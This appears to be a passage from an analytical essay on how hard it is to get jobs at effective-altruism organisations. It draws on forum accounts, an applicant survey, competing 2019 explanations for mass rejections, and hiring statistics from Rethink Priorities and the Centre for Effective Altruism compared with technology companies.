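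For the nine research candidates with test results, the first-stage score had almost no correlation with the work-test score (−0.06). For the seven operations candidates, the correlation was 0.57. The research result could mean that the first stage was rejecting people more or less at random, but the sample is tiny, and the Foundation had already removed the low scorers, which tends to hide any correlation.

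The round also took about 400 hours of staff time, or 200 for each offer. The Foundation expected a future round to take about 250 hours, because it had already designed the process. It was considering a trial of up to four weeks. A later commenter objected that most people would have to leave their jobs to do such a trial, when the chance of an offer had been 50%.

A hiring process can have a low acceptance rate without taking much of applicants' time. Giving What We Can's *Hiring retrospective* describes a round with about 145 applications and one hire, a rate of 0.7%. All but 24 applicants stopped after a set of short questions. Those 24 took a two-hour test, and five went on to an 11-hour trial. The tests and trials took about 103 hours in total. *From job posting to hire* reports 424 applications and three hires, also a rate of 0.7%. Completing every step took a candidate about six hours.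 Both employers were more selective than Charity Science but asked for far less time.

### What a run of rejections can show

Someone in the 2019 thread said that anyone who writes such a post is likely to be an outlier. The applicant partly agreed, since they knew nobody else who had applied for quite as many positions, but they had also received several private messages from people with similar experiences. The post quickly gathered 100 votes, which a commenter thought was more than any earlier post on the forum. Readers voted for it because they found it important or sympathetic, so the count doesn't measure how many of them had been through the same thing.

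Bad luck alone could produce a run of rejections like the applicant's. If someone has the same chance p of success in every application and the results are independent, the chance of 15 failures in a row is (1 − p)^15. That is 63% at the Effective Altruism Foundation's offer rate of 3%, and still 21% for a much better candidate with a 10% chance each time. Real results aren't independent, because the same person brings the same weaknesses to every employer, and this makes long runs of failure more common than the formula implies.

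The five final-stage rejections are harder to explain by luck. At both Charity Science and the Effective Altruism Foundation, half the people who did a trial got a job or an offer. If the applicant had faced those odds each time, the chance of five rejections in a row would have been about 3%. With three equally good finalists for each post, it would have been 13%. The applicant didn't say how many finalists there were, so this is at most weak evidence that something other than chance was involved.

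One well-documented case refutes the idea that anyone with excellent grades and real commitment will soon find work at an EA organisation. But we can't infer from it how common such cases are. We also can't infer whether the applicant would have been good at the jobs, since academic prizes and publications aren't the same as skill at operations or grantmaking.

A second pseudonymous post shows how much an applicant's reported acceptance rate can depend on when they write. In *On failing to get EA jobs*, posted in April 2024, Ávila reported no acceptances and 18 rejections, mostly from early-career programmes and jobs in AI safety. Twelve of the 18 were "in EA". The itemised list has 14 entries, including two research grants, an employer that never replied and a part-time job that went to someone else before the interview. Two months later, Ávila reported about nine more rejections and three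 acceptances, which raised the acceptance rate from zero in 18 to three in about 30, or roughly 10%. Ávila had decided to write the post while still waiting for other answers, because getting a job might take away the motivation to write it.

Unlike the 2019 applicant, Ávila was mostly rejected in the first round, which probably took less time but gave no clue about what was wrong. Ávila asked for a single sentence of feedback, even a hurtful one, and for statistics on previously accepted applicants, such as the share with PhDs.

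Some commenters thought such statistics would be misleading. Suppose more than half of successful applicants have PhDs. That could be because more than half of all applicants have them, in which case a PhD may make no difference. Or perhaps one in ten applicants with a PhD succeeds, compared with one in 100 without. Readers can tell which is true only if the employer publishes the acceptance rate for each group. Even then, the difference might disappear among people who meet the stated requirements, and the figures could put off good candidates for no reason.

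### A survey of job-seekers

Julia Michaels studied applicants' experiences more systematically in *Thank You For Your Time* (July 2024). She had applied for 17 roles at EA organisations herself, with 15 rejections and two withdrawals. In August and September 2023, she surveyed job-seekers through two of the movement's Slack channels, a careers organisation's chat server and the 80,000 Hours group on LinkedIn. She received 91 responses and interviewed 19 respondents for about 15 minutes each.

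Of the respondents, 47% were early in their careers (less than ten years' experience), 26% were in mid-career, 17% had recently graduated, 7% were students and 3% had at least 20 years' experience. Switching fields is hard for experienced people too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience described entering AI safety as their most complicated career change.

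Michaels asked the 91 people surveyed how they felt about their job search. Of the 84 who answered, 75 expressed negative feelings such as stress, frustration or hopelessness (89% of those who answered and 82% of everyone surveyed). Only five expressed anything positive. She suspected that looking for work is hard on people everywhere, but she had no comparison group outside the movement.

When Michaels asked what was stopping them from finding the right job, the most common answer was needing to change fields (19 mentions), followed by low confidence and similar problems (15) and competition for roles (13). Age had 11 mentions, split between being too young and too old, and immigration or perceived regional discrimination also had 11. Ten people mentioned unreasonable demands during hiring. Michaels grouped these free-text answers into themes, so the counts show how often people thought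 to mention each problem, not how many applicants it affected.

The interviewees had been searching for between one month and three years, with an average of four months. Most complained of a lack of transparency, even when the employer had set out every stage in advance. Michaels took them to mean that they knew the steps but not how employers decided. Many had received no useful feedback after long tests. When employers did comment, they were mostly positive, so applicants couldn't tell whether the same fault was causing every rejection. This is another reason to be cautious about the 2019 applicant being told they had cleared the bar.

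The interviews also give some idea of who has trouble applying. Several people were running out of savings. One had no reliable computer or internet connection at home and could apply only from work, on their employer's equipment. Others couldn't take time away from a job or family for a trial, even a paid one. If people like this drop out early, employers lose candidates without learning how good they were.

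Michaels set out to survey people who were looking for work at the time, so anyone who had found a job quickly, or had given up and left, was less likely to take part. She also didn't report how many applications the respondents had made or how many ended up with jobs, so her data can't provide a person-level rate. The only rate in the study is her estimate, based on earlier forum posts, that 47 to 124 people are rejected for each open role. That corresponds to an application-level rate of roughly 0.8% to 2.1%.

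Her interviewees suggested that employers publish salaries, set closing dates and give feedback to anyone who had done several interviews or tests. One also proposed closing each round after 100 applications. That would limit the hours wasted on each job, but it would favour people who hear about jobs early, and two of the Effective Altruism Foundation's four trial candidates had applied only after someone persuaded them to.

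## Explanations offered in 2019 for the mass rejections

Within about three months of the post on twenty applications without an offer, members of the movement had published several rival explanations of why employers were rejecting so many capable people. They all thought something was scarce, but disagreed about whether it was particular skills, the ability to assess people, connections and managers, jobs that people want for more than the pay, or money. Agarwalla (2020) later listed some of these posts in *Collection of constraints in EA*, along with one whose author blamed members' personal aversion to risk.

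### Skills

80,000 Hours had given its explanation before the post appeared. In a clarification on 12 November 2018, it said that fields usually lack particular skills rather than talent in general. It compared the term "talent gap" to "tool gap", because someone who lacks a tool needs to know which one.

Carrick Flynn, who handled recruitment at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in 2017 that AI strategy, the study of how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, most needed people who could do "disentanglement", meaning turning vague questions into ones that other researchers can work on. He expected few jobs for anyone else until those people made progress. Flynn blamed both the shortage of this skill and the limited capacity of institutions to take on new researchers.

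80,000 Hours advised people whose skills didn't match the current gaps to keep building their careers or to earn to give. In April 2019, it added a notice to its original 2015 article warning that the article might mislead anyone who hadn't read the clarification.

An 80,000 Hours staff member made the same case in the comments on *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, replying to a question about why the organization had only two or so career coaches. He said coaches need deep knowledge of effective altruism and skill at advising people, and that most good candidates have other excellent options. He added that hiring and training took a lot of staff time, so even for this role the shortage of skilled candidates wasn't the only limit.

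If a lack of skills is the main problem, acceptance rates should differ widely between types of work, and posts that need a rare profile should stay empty however many people apply. One 2019 selection round fits this. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, had about 20 places in its programme but took only 17 people, according to *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, a blog post whose author had corresponded with the organisation.

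The explanation works less well for generalist roles. Max Daniel wrote in the 2019 thread that few EA organisations seemed to have an explicit model of the skills their most competitive jobs required, so people could find out whether they fitted only by applying. Without such a model, an employer can't name the skill an applicant lacks. Skills may also be too narrow a goal. *The career and the community* (2019) advised most members to spend their first few working years building career capital, meaning anything that better positions them to do good later, and stressed that this includes more than skills.

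### Assessment

On 9 March 2019 Toon Alfrink published *EA is vetting-constrained*, at first anonymously because he was involved in projects that might need money from the funders he was criticising. The movement had billions of dollars and a surplus of talented people looking for work, but few new organisations were getting funded. He estimated that at least 10 to 20 new organisations would gladly use the money to employ these people, and he knew at least five of the founders personally.

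Alfrink suggested that funders had too few staff to judge whether founders could do what they proposed. A grantmaker who can't check a proposal in time will take the safer option of waiting or funding an established organisation. New organisations then don't get started, and job-seekers compete for jobs at the existing ones. Alternatively, grantmakers may have examined the new organisations and found them below standard. He thought both explanations were probably partly true.

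His evidence was a few anecdotes. One funder invited a start-up to an interview and rejected it, then explained that, as a funder, it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and relied more on references. Another start-up approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and still hadn't replied.

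Two grantmakers replied that vetting wasn't quite the bottleneck. Denise Melchin managed the EA Meta Fund, which supports organisations that build the movement. In its first open round, the fund received far fewer applications than she had expected, and she would have had time to examine more. It funded about a quarter of the applications. She was reasonably confident that another half fell short, and when she investigated the borderline remainder, her first impression usually held. A year later the fund was still getting only about 12 applications per round. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy thought Alfrink was roughly right, but said the remaining projects needed more than vetting, because often a founder had a vague idea and needed help to sharpen it or find a team.

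A commenter pointed out that how much vetting a funder needs also depends on its standards, since no amount is enough if the bar is infinitely high and none is needed if there is no bar. The commenter suspected the bar was too high. Zabel suspected that lowering the bar would be bad for the world, but said she couldn't easily explain why.

Alfrink wrote that grant funders short of time relied on reputation. A commenter noticed that hiring seemed to work the opposite way, since employers put someone with an excellent CV through weeks of tests and then rejected them. Employers spent plenty of time on candidates but, as Muehlhauser described at Open Philanthropy, lacked a reliable way to tell who would do the job well.

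Another account in the 2019 thread supports this. It came from a manager who had hired around 20 times before, spending 20 to 40 hours on each role. Their first hire for an EA role took eight months and hundreds of hours. They eventually made offers to two people they had recorded strong feelings about early on, so most of the extra work had apparently added little. They blamed the long process on the unusual job and their fear of making a bad hire.

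If assessment is the bottleneck, better tests should lead to more hires from the same applicants. Testing people once for many employers would also help. A commenter proposed this on the model of TripleByte, a company that screened programmers.

Applicants learn very little from a rejection without reasons. If the chance of success is p, such a rejection carries −log₂(1 − p) bits of information. Alfrink calculated in 2021 that one rejection email from a funder contained about 0.3 bits, based on the 20% chance he had given himself. With a 3% chance, it would have contained 0.04 bits. An applicant could receive dozens of these rejections without finding out whether they lacked a skill or the employer had misjudged them.

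### Connections and structure

Ray Arnold attributed the rejections to personal connections. In *Dealing with Network Constraints (My Model of EA Careers)*, published on 28 February 2019, he argued that new projects rarely have the money or time for a formal hiring round, so founders start working with people they already know. People inside the network hear about these projects early, and average competence is often enough to be useful, because most projects need a website and someone to handle taxes and administration. Outsiders, he wrote, see only the advertised jobs and compete for those.

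Arnold got his own job this way. He joined the team behind LessWrong, a discussion site with close ties to the movement, when it had only two members, both of whom knew him well. The team later grew to five, hiring about one person a year. He estimated its general competence at between the 60th and 90th percentiles.

If he was right, the published acceptance rates leave out the easiest way in, because a founder who recruits a friend receives no applications to count. But few people could get in this way either. Arnold's very rough guess was that 5 to 30 organisations were hiring 5 to 100 people a year, and a reader noted that even 100 jobs a year would be too few for thousands of newcomers. The origins of Open Philanthropy's best test performers in 2018 fit his account but don't prove it.

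Six days after Arnold's post, Kulveit (2019), in *What to do with people?*, blamed a lack of structure. He started from a remark by the grantmaker Nick Beckstead that the movement had no equivalent of Teach for America, which trains large numbers of graduates for one clearly defined task. He argued that members of the movement are good at ranking options and choosing the best one, and that they tend to attract people like themselves. As a result, several hundred graduates with similar backgrounds rank their career options, get the same answer and all apply to be research analysts at Open Philanthropy, while specialised roles stay open and there is always more work than people to do it.

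Kulveit estimated that the applicants for some jobs collectively spent years of work competing for each one. This is plausible, since 400 people spending ten hours each would total 4,000 hours, or about two working years.

His remedy was to divide large problems into parts and put people in charge of each part. Nobody can coordinate 10,000 individuals, and coordinating even 200 local groups is difficult, but 5 to 25 regional coordinators between the centre and the groups would make the work manageable. Similarly, 80,000 Hours could teach local organisers to give career advice instead of coaching only a few people itself.

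A commenter called Moses thought this was an elaborate way of saying that managers were scarce. He thought a hundred people needed managing for every one willing to manage others, so job-seekers should stop looking for a boss and start something themselves. Somebody replied that most people lack the skills to do that. Arnold liked the proposal but thought it was circular, because building the missing structure would itself require structure. He also warned that growing too quickly kills organisations.

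Others doubted that volunteers could fill the gap, since GiveWell had found them unreliable. Kulveit, who had helped found the Czech Wikimedia chapter, cited Wikipedia as a counterexample. He argued that the distribution of time matters more than pay. He thought ten volunteers who each give a tenth of their time achieve much less than six such volunteers and a coordinator who gives 40%, although both groups work the same total hours.

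Kulveit's explanation implies that an organisation that adds managers should be able to hire more of the people it now rejects, while Arnold's implies that it would also have to get to know them.

### Status and belonging

In March 2019 a former GiveWell analyst argued that cutting pay, the standard economic remedy when too many people want a job, wouldn't work at EA organisations because their jobs also provide goods that are hard to buy. The analyst listed social status within the movement, a sense of purpose, reassurance of having close to the greatest possible impact, and membership of an admired group. While at GiveWell, the analyst had been surprised by how people in these circles treated even an entry-level employee. Employers can't easily remove these benefits, and mostly wouldn't want to, so the surplus of applicants should last.

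The EA Hotel, which housed people working on effective-altruist projects, had advertised a full-time job that paid only a place in the hotel, and ten people applied. Nobody applied when it offered a job with a negative salary.

The analyst guessed that cutting Open Philanthropy's starting salary by $10,000 to $15,000 would reduce its applicants from 800 to 500 or 600. Open Philanthropy had not published a total, so the 800 is also uncertain. A commenter calculated that this implied an elasticity between one and two, meaning that a 10% pay cut would reduce applicants by 10–20%. Labour-market estimates are usually below one. If the guess was right, these applicants cared more about pay than most people do, although hundreds would still have applied at the lower salary.

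A member of 80,000 Hours' staff objected that making the jobs less attractive would be a bad idea in any case, because it would drive applicants away at random or lose the most experienced ones first, since they can be choosier. The staff member argued that this would do harm because employers were reporting that they didn't have plenty of equally good candidates.

Advice and publicity may also increase the number of applicants. Daniel suggested in the 2019 thread that jobs at EA organisations look like the best option when advisers agree on their value but not on the value of alternatives such as cybersecurity training. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job-search frustrations* cautioned that the 80,000 Hours job board could be missing many promising roles, especially ones less familiar to the movement.

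Another commenter claimed that the Centre for Effective Altruism judged local groups largely by how many members reached interviews for jobs at EA organisations. The person running the Centre's grant programme for these groups replied that it also counted outcomes such as places on economics doctorates and jobs at Facebook's AI lab, and expected most of the total to come from outside EA organisations.

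If people are applying for the status, well-known employers should receive far more applications than little-known ones offering similar work and pay. The analyst thought demand for jobs was higher at Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours than at New Incentives, a health charity, but gave no figures.

In May 2019 Jon Behar set out the economics more fully in *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*. He proposed calling an organisation talent-constrained only if it can't reasonably easily hire the people it needs while offering competitive pay. This is stricter than 80,000 Hours' definition because it excludes employers that pay badly and can't recruit.

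In Behar's model, low pay reduces the supply of candidates and changes who they are. Suppose a job pays $60,000. A recent graduate who could earn $50,000 elsewhere gains by taking it, and may value the status highly. Someone with 15 years' experience, a mortgage and a $250,000 salary would lose $190,000 a year. The employer gets many junior applicants and hardly any senior ones, even if the wider economy has plenty of experienced people.

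Employers sometimes defend low pay as a test of commitment. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* quotes Karnofsky's observation from GiveWell that some people need much more money than others even when they believe strongly in the mission. Behar concluded that willingness to accept low pay was a poor guide to either altruism or suitability. A commenter said they more often heard a different argument, that people who really want a particular job will take it at 60% of the market rate, so paying more attracts few extra candidates. An employer would have to test this by raising pay and counting experienced applicants separately, because the total could stay much the same even if more of them applied.

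### Money

Peter Hurford, who helped run Rethink Priorities, argued in the 2019 thread that many EA organisations needed more money as well as more talent, and that too few people controlled the funding. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* quotes him saying that he himself had no trouble finding junior staff and was turning down strong senior applicants he would have loved to hire. Someone else in the thread could name five or even ten new charities that would immediately use donations to create jobs.

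Hurford wanted paid work tests to become normal, but noted that paying applicants would make hiring more expensive for organisations already short of funds.

The main objection to the funding explanation was that donors may turn a project down because they expect it to achieve little. Funding it would create jobs, but not necessarily useful ones. A defender answered that a new organisation needs either a track record or someone willing to spend a long time evaluating it, and many have neither. On this account, the lack of money results partly from Alfrink's vetting problem.

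Commenters then debated whether donors should fund second-best projects. One said that if a dollar does ten units of good at one organisation, or five at another while also creating a job, the donor should obviously choose the ten. Someone replied that the best organisations supposedly had all the money they could use, in which case the choice was between zero and five units of good.

Hurford also argued to Kulveit that earning to give could use an almost unlimited number of people. Kulveit asked how much additional effective work would happen if Open Philanthropy had another $1 billion. He thought structure and connections limited the work more than money did. Hurford pointed out that GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty, could absorb hundreds of millions of dollars or more. This is a good reason to donate, but large cash transfers would create few of the research and movement-building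 jobs that people were applying for.

### Five explanations for one acceptance rate

Suppose an employer receives 200 applications and hires two people, an application-level rate of 1%. Any of the following could be true:

| Scarce thing | What lies behind the 1% |
|---|---|
| Skills | Only two applicants could do the job. |
| Assessment | Forty could do it, but the tests identify only two. |
| Connections and structure | Forty could do it, but the managers know or can supervise only two. |
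| Status and belonging | Forty could do it and two are enough. Similar jobs at less admired employers attract few people. |
| Money | Forty could do it and there is work and supervision for ten, but the budget covers two. |

To tell the explanations apart, we would need other observations. This table gives one for each pair:

| Explanations | What to try or look for | Result if the first is right | Result if the second is right |
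|---|---|---|---|
| Skills or assessment | Give a random sample of rejected applicants a trial | Most do badly | Many do well |
| Skills or connections | Introduce rejected applicants to founders and managers | They still can't do the work | They find useful work without retraining |
| Skills or status | Ask whether the post was filled and how good the runner-up was | Post empty, or runner-up much worse | Post filled, runner-up nearly as good |
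| Skills or money | Give the employer money for more posts | The posts stay empty | It hires the runners-up |
| Assessment or connections | Give employers reliable test scores for strangers | They hire more strangers | They still hire people they know |
| Assessment or status | Give employers reliable test scores for all applicants | They hire more people | They hire the same number |
| Assessment or money | Look at funders' undecided and approved proposals | Money sits unspent while proposals wait | Approved proposals go unfunded |
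| Connections or status | Advertise an obscure project's job as widely as a famous employer's | Many people apply | Few people apply |
| Connections or money | Fund more posts without adding managers or contacts | Hiring barely changes | Hiring rises |
| Status or money | Fund new jobs at little-known organisations | Rejected applicants keep trying the famous ones | They take the new jobs |

The evidence from 2019 covers only a few of these rows, and it comes from different employers. Charity Entrepreneurship's unfilled places suggest that skills were scarce, while Hurford's strong runners-up suggest that Rethink Priorities could have hired more people with a larger budget. Both explanations can be right, and one shortage can cause another. If low pay puts off experienced people, an employer will have too few managers to assess junior applicants well or supervise them. More money would then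 help only if the employer spent it on senior staff first.

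## Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism, 2020 to 2022

In November 2021 a member of the effective-altruism group at Georgia Tech asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether jobs on the movement's main problems had become easier to get. The student had thought most people could not get these jobs, partly because of the 2019 post about twenty applications. But an acquaintance, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, had said that EA organisations were hiring much more than two years earlier. The student told the group this, and added that employers were apparently having some trouble hiring as many people as they wanted. The student asked forum readers whether this was accurate, and whether employers were desperate for anyone willing and able or short only of "top-notch talent".

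Jeyapragasan replied that he still thought these jobs were hard to get. He was fairly confident only that getting paid for such work, through a job or a grant, had become easier than it was a few years earlier.

### Estimates for the whole movement

Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, thought the student had changed their mind in the wrong direction. Of the 2,166 people in the movement who answered the 2020 EA Survey, about 135 (6.2%) said they worked at an EA organisation. Sempere doubted that the number of such jobs had doubled in the previous year. He put the chance of getting into any EA organisation at 10% at most, and more likely 2% to 5%.

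This figure's denominator includes members who have never looked for such a job, so it isn't a true person-level rate. The Georgia Tech group had three organisers and about 50 members, a ratio of about 6%, yet it had accepted everyone who wanted to become an organiser. Student organising roles are much easier to get than salaried jobs, but the example shows how far the share of members who hold a role can differ from the share of interested people who get one when most members have other plans.

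Another reply adjusted both the numerator and the denominator of Sempere's fraction. Counting work for employers outside the movement raised the share of respondents in relevant jobs to about 34%, though not all of them may have been working on the problems they considered most important. Only about 20% of respondents described themselves as highly engaged. If nearly all the serious candidates come from that fifth, their chances are up to five times as good as Sempere's figure suggests. However, someone who had worked on the survey's population estimates replied that many successful applicants were not highly engaged when they applied, which makes the real pool larger than that fifth.

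In the same reply, the commenter wrote that the Centre for Effective Altruism and Rethink Priorities had both roughly doubled their staff in a year, and that Redwood Research, a new AI safety organisation, had already hired more than ten people. The commenter knew a handful of very committed recent graduates, and a large majority of them had found a job or a grant. Most of them had gone to top universities or lived near one of the movement's hubs.

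David Moss, who led survey research at Rethink Priorities, supplied figures from the 2019 EA Survey. Respondents most often named too few job opportunities as a barrier to their involvement in effective altruism (32%). The difficulty of getting a job at an EA organisation came third. That year, 36.6% of respondents included work for an EA nonprofit in their career plans.

That 36.6% compares with 6.2% who had such a job in 2020, so about six people were considering this work for every one doing it. The ratio is rough because respondents could list several plans, some did not intend to apply soon, and some already had the job. It still suggests a surplus of would-be applicants around 2019 and 2020. As Moss pointed out, it can't show whether this had changed by late 2021.

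Someone suggested that the next survey ask members how many applications they write. Moss thought hiring data from employers would be more useful. He argued that if people give up because jobs are too hard to get, the number of applications falls and the market looks less competitive, even though nobody has found work. The number also falls when there are fewer jobs to apply for, which is when finding one is hardest.

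The stories people post on the forum are a poor substitute. One commenter noted that someone who found a job easily might not write about it for fear of seeming boastful or insensitive.

### Rethink Priorities: sixty applications per offer

Rethink Priorities does research for funders and charities on topics such as animal welfare, global health and the long-term future. A staff member answered the November 2021 question with a list of the roles it had recruited for since 2020. For non-management roles, it regularly received 60 or more applications per offer, an offer rate of about 1.7% or lower. Management roles consistently drew far fewer. For rounds that were still open, the list used a best guess at the number of hires.

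The staff member saw no real trend in the counts. But there seemed to be more highly qualified applicants for research and operations jobs, so those jobs were probably getting harder to get.

The lack of a trend is weak evidence about whether job-seekers' chances had improved, because the same people may have been applying for more jobs and Rethink Priorities was growing quickly. Rethink Priorities (2022) expected to hire 32 people during 2022, for a total of 58 permanent staff. The movement was also gaining members, and the number of applications per offer doesn't show whether it was growing faster than Rethink Priorities.

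Rethink Priorities' 2021 programme for visiting fellows and interns was about as competitive as its jobs. It received nearly 665 applications and invited 11 people, nine as fellows and two as interns, for a period between June and September. All 11 took up their places, so the offer rate and the hire rate were both about 1.7%.

The busiest job round was for an operations associate in 2021. In a public question-and-answer session that November, Rethink Priorities said its latest operations round, probably the same one, had drawn about 200 applications. Abraham Rowe, the chief operating officer, considered about 150 of them qualified "at least on paper". If the round filled one post, those 150 applicants had an average chance of about 0.7%.

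Three-quarters of the applicants in this round passed at least a reading of their CVs. Employers often play down a low acceptance rate by saying that many applicants were never realistic candidates, but that doesn't explain the rate here. The round is good evidence of an applicant surplus for operations work at one employer, although nobody knows how many of the 150 would have done the job well.

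Rowe was answering someone who recalled the conventional wisdom that a lack of operations staff and managers stopped the movement from turning money into useful work. He said Rethink Priorities hadn't been short of operations candidates. He suggested that the bottleneck might have been bigger around 2018, and that the movement had since grown or reached more people with the right skills. Or Rethink Priorities might have reached more candidates than other organisations did, because it put a lot of time into recruiting and advertised very widely. He guessed that at least 80% of the finalists were already familiar with effective altruism, despite the wide advertising.

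### What limited Rethink Priorities' hiring

The organisation said in the question-and-answer session that it was short of money and got far more qualified applicants than it could hire. The session was also a fundraising appeal, so the organisation had a reason to stress money over other limits. Staff were not entirely consistent about which limit mattered most. Rowe called funding the biggest constraint on growth, followed by management. In a longer answer, staff listed seven possible constraints, including researchers, research questions, managers, operations staff and money. They wrote that the ability to manage people and projects was probably the most important limit at the time, and that neither researchers nor questions would run short soon. They added that the organisation also needed more money, but was optimistic about getting it from existing funders, whom it hadn't recently asked.

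On either account, the limit was not a lack of researchers. This matches Hurford's earlier experience. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* reports that he had turned down strong applicants, which he blamed on too few managers, the risk of growing too fast, and a lack of money.

Rethink Priorities responded to the shortage of managers by offering management training and hiring two senior research managers from outside. One purpose of its 2021 fellowship was to let researchers practise managing someone. It also recruited operations staff a few months before it expected to need them. Rowe thought more qualified people had been applying for recent management jobs, though the numbers for those jobs were still much lower than for others.

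The following year's 32 hires fit Kulveit's 2019 claim that a lack of structure was keeping capable people out of work, since the organisation hired many more people after adding managers. But it must also have found the money for their salaries, so we can't tell from its growth whether management or funding mattered more.

Even with this many applicants, Rethink Priorities couldn't find everyone it was looking for. Linch Zhang, a researcher there, said nobody on the staff worked on biosecurity (preventing pandemics and other biological threats) mainly because none of the people hired to work on the long-term future had experience or a strong interest in it. He had hoped to start with an intern in the summer of 2021. He asked promising people to apply, found outside experts who agreed to help supervise, and included assessment questions that should have been easier for people with a background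 in biology. But the strongest candidates had neither the background nor much interest in the subject.

One of the most oversubscribed programmes in the movement, with nearly 665 applications, ended without a suitable person for biosecurity work. Zhang described the problem as circular, since biosecurity specialists don't apply to an organisation that does no biosecurity. More applications of the usual sort wouldn't have solved it. The organisation was also divided over how much it wanted the work, because its staff were already spread thinly across many projects, so the unmet demand was perhaps not very strong.

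Rethink Priorities' careers page likewise says that the organisation usually receives many highly qualified applicants but has the time and budget to advance only a few, and that the most common reason for rejection is that a candidate's experience doesn't match some very specific need. This explanation is kind to rejected candidates and hard for outsiders to check. The page also says that the organisation sets all salaries with a formula based on job title and experience, and doesn't negotiate. It therefore can't offer a rare specialist more money than anyone else with the same title and experience, which may partly explain why some needs go unmet.

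During the question-and-answer session, a staff member warned readers against planning several years of their lives around getting a job at Rethink Priorities. The staff member said that competition had increased and that the hiring process was imperfect and could easily overlook very good researchers.

### Twelve vacancies at the Centre for Effective Altruism

In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism published an analysis of 12 vacancies it had recruited for between January 2021 and April 2022, while it was growing quickly. Its records covered 34 roles, but it left out 22 of them, for example because recruitment was still under way, a team had kept its own records, or the role was in operations. The results therefore describe about a third of the Centre's recruitment, and they omit the operations jobs, which would have been the easiest to compare with Rowe's figures.

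Seven of the 12 were main roles, such as events generalist and product manager, for which the Centre ran full hiring rounds. They averaged 54 applications each. The other five were "expressions of interest", which let people put themselves forward for work the Centre might want done eventually but wasn't actively hiring for. These averaged 53.

About 48% of applicants for the main roles got past the initial screening, compared with 21% for the expressions of interest, for which the Centre had announced a higher bar. The Centre hired one person for each of five main roles and two people in the events generalist round. One role went unfilled, and none of the expressions of interest led directly to a hire.

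The Centre first reported that it had hired 2.4% of applicants for its main roles, but this figure left out the role it didn't fill. An anonymous commenter divided seven hires by all the applications for the seven roles and got 1.85%. The Centre conceded that the commenter's figure was more useful here, because 2.4% was the chance of being hired in a round that produced a hire. Including the expressions of interest lowers the rate to 1.1%.

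| Vacancies counted | Applications | Hires | Application-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six main roles that ended in a hire | about 290 | 7 | 2.4% |
| All seven main roles | about 376 | 7 | 1.9% |
| Seven main roles and five expressions of interest | about 641 | 7 | 1.1% |

The first total in the table is calculated from the 2.4%, and the others from the averages. The difference between the top two rows implies that the unfilled role received roughly 85 applications, well above the average of 54. The Centre didn't say why it hired nobody. Leaving out unfilled roles removes the rounds in which every applicant failed, and here it removed what was probably one of the most popular roles.

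The argument for the 1.1% figure is weaker. The commenter wanted to include expressions of interest because people applied in the same numbers despite worse odds, and so clearly wanted those jobs. But a member of the Centre's staff explained that the expressions of interest worked partly as a waiting list. When a full product manager round opened, staff contacted everyone who had expressed interest in that kind of job and moved those who were still looking into the new round. Someone hired this way would count as a failure in one round and a success in the next. The staff member thought in retrospect that the analysis would have been better without the expressions of interest.

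The 1.9% figure understates an applicant's chance of getting something out of the process, because it counts only people the Centre hired for the role they had applied for. The Centre sometimes hired applicants into another team, created new roles for them or referred them elsewhere. In a 2019 copyeditor round, for example, 183 people applied for one post, a hire rate of 0.5%. A member of the Centre's staff wrote in the 2021 thread that they had also referred several strong applicants to other organisations, so the success rate could be seen as one in 61, which would mean that three of the 183 found work through the round.

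The rounds required much less work from applicants than the ones people complained about in 2019. The application form for most roles had only two free-text questions. The Centre estimated that applicants who passed the initial screening for a main role spent an average of 1.9 hours on the rest of the process, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 4.6 hours. The average is low because most people left before the work trial, which took about 20 hours. A reader complained that the estimate left out the time spent on the application itself, which someone deciding whether to apply would want to know.

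### The comparison with technology companies

The Centre described one round in full, for a product manager to run the website EffectiveAltruism.org:

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 52 | – |
| Screening interview | 28 | 54% |
| Trial task | 20 | 71% |
| Interview with the people operations team | 7 | 35% |
| Work trial | 2 | 29% |
| Hired | 1 | 50% |

The Centre for Effective Altruism chose the product manager role for comparison because technology companies also hire product managers, and Ashby, a recruiting platform, had published figures on its customers' hiring. Those companies hired 4% of applicants, compared with 2% at the Centre. The Centre concluded that it might be slightly more selective but that the difference didn't seem large. Its summary originally made the stronger claim that an applicant's chance of an offer was similar to the industry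 average.

The anonymous commenter objected that the Centre had compared hires when the claim was about offers. Candidates turned down about half of the technology companies' offers, so those companies made roughly two offers for each hire, whereas candidates accepted all of the Centre's offers.

| Measure | Centre for Effective Altruism | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Hires per applicant | 2% | 4% |
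| Offers per applicant | 2% | 8–9% |
| Offers per person who passed the first screen | 4% | 17% |
| Hires per person at the late interview stage | 14% | 20% |
| Offers per person at the late interview stage | 14% | 40% |

The companies were also growing fast, and their jobs were probably harder to get than the average product manager job. The commenter therefore thought the Centre was much more selective than companies that were already selective. They added that the consulting firm McKinsey hires about 1% of applicants but makes an offer to roughly one in eight of those who pass its résumé screen, compared with about one in 20 at the Centre.

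The commenter was right that offer rates of one in 52 and one in 12 are not similar, and the Centre deleted that sentence from the summary. Two differences of about the same size account for the fourfold gap. The Centre had about twice as many applicants per hire, and it needed only half as many offers to make a hire. The second difference depends on how often candidates decline offers, which reflects the candidates as much as the employer.

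To the commenter, a 100% acceptance rate strongly suggested that even the Centre's best candidates had few other attractive offers in the movement. The staff member thought the Centre's applicants were more dedicated than people whom a recruiting agency sends to a technology company, who may have no particular interest in the company. Both explanations could easily be true, and seven accepted offers can't distinguish between them. For an applicant who wants to know the chance of being offered the job, the offer rate is the right figure regardless of why candidates accept.

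The two funnels may also start at different points. The first step in the companies' figures is from a "screen" to the hiring manager. If that means a screening call, their 4% leaves out everyone rejected from their CV alone, and the Centre's rate should be measured from its 28 screening interviews instead of its 52 applications. Its hire rate would then be 3.6%, almost the same as the companies', but its offer rate would still be less than half of theirs.

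### Experienced people who didn't apply

The staff member doubted that the Centre was more selective mainly because none of the finalists in the product manager round had ever held that job title, though they had worked in related roles. In a later round to hire another product manager, neither of the two people who had got furthest had held the title. The staff member would have been surprised to see this happen regularly at technology companies.

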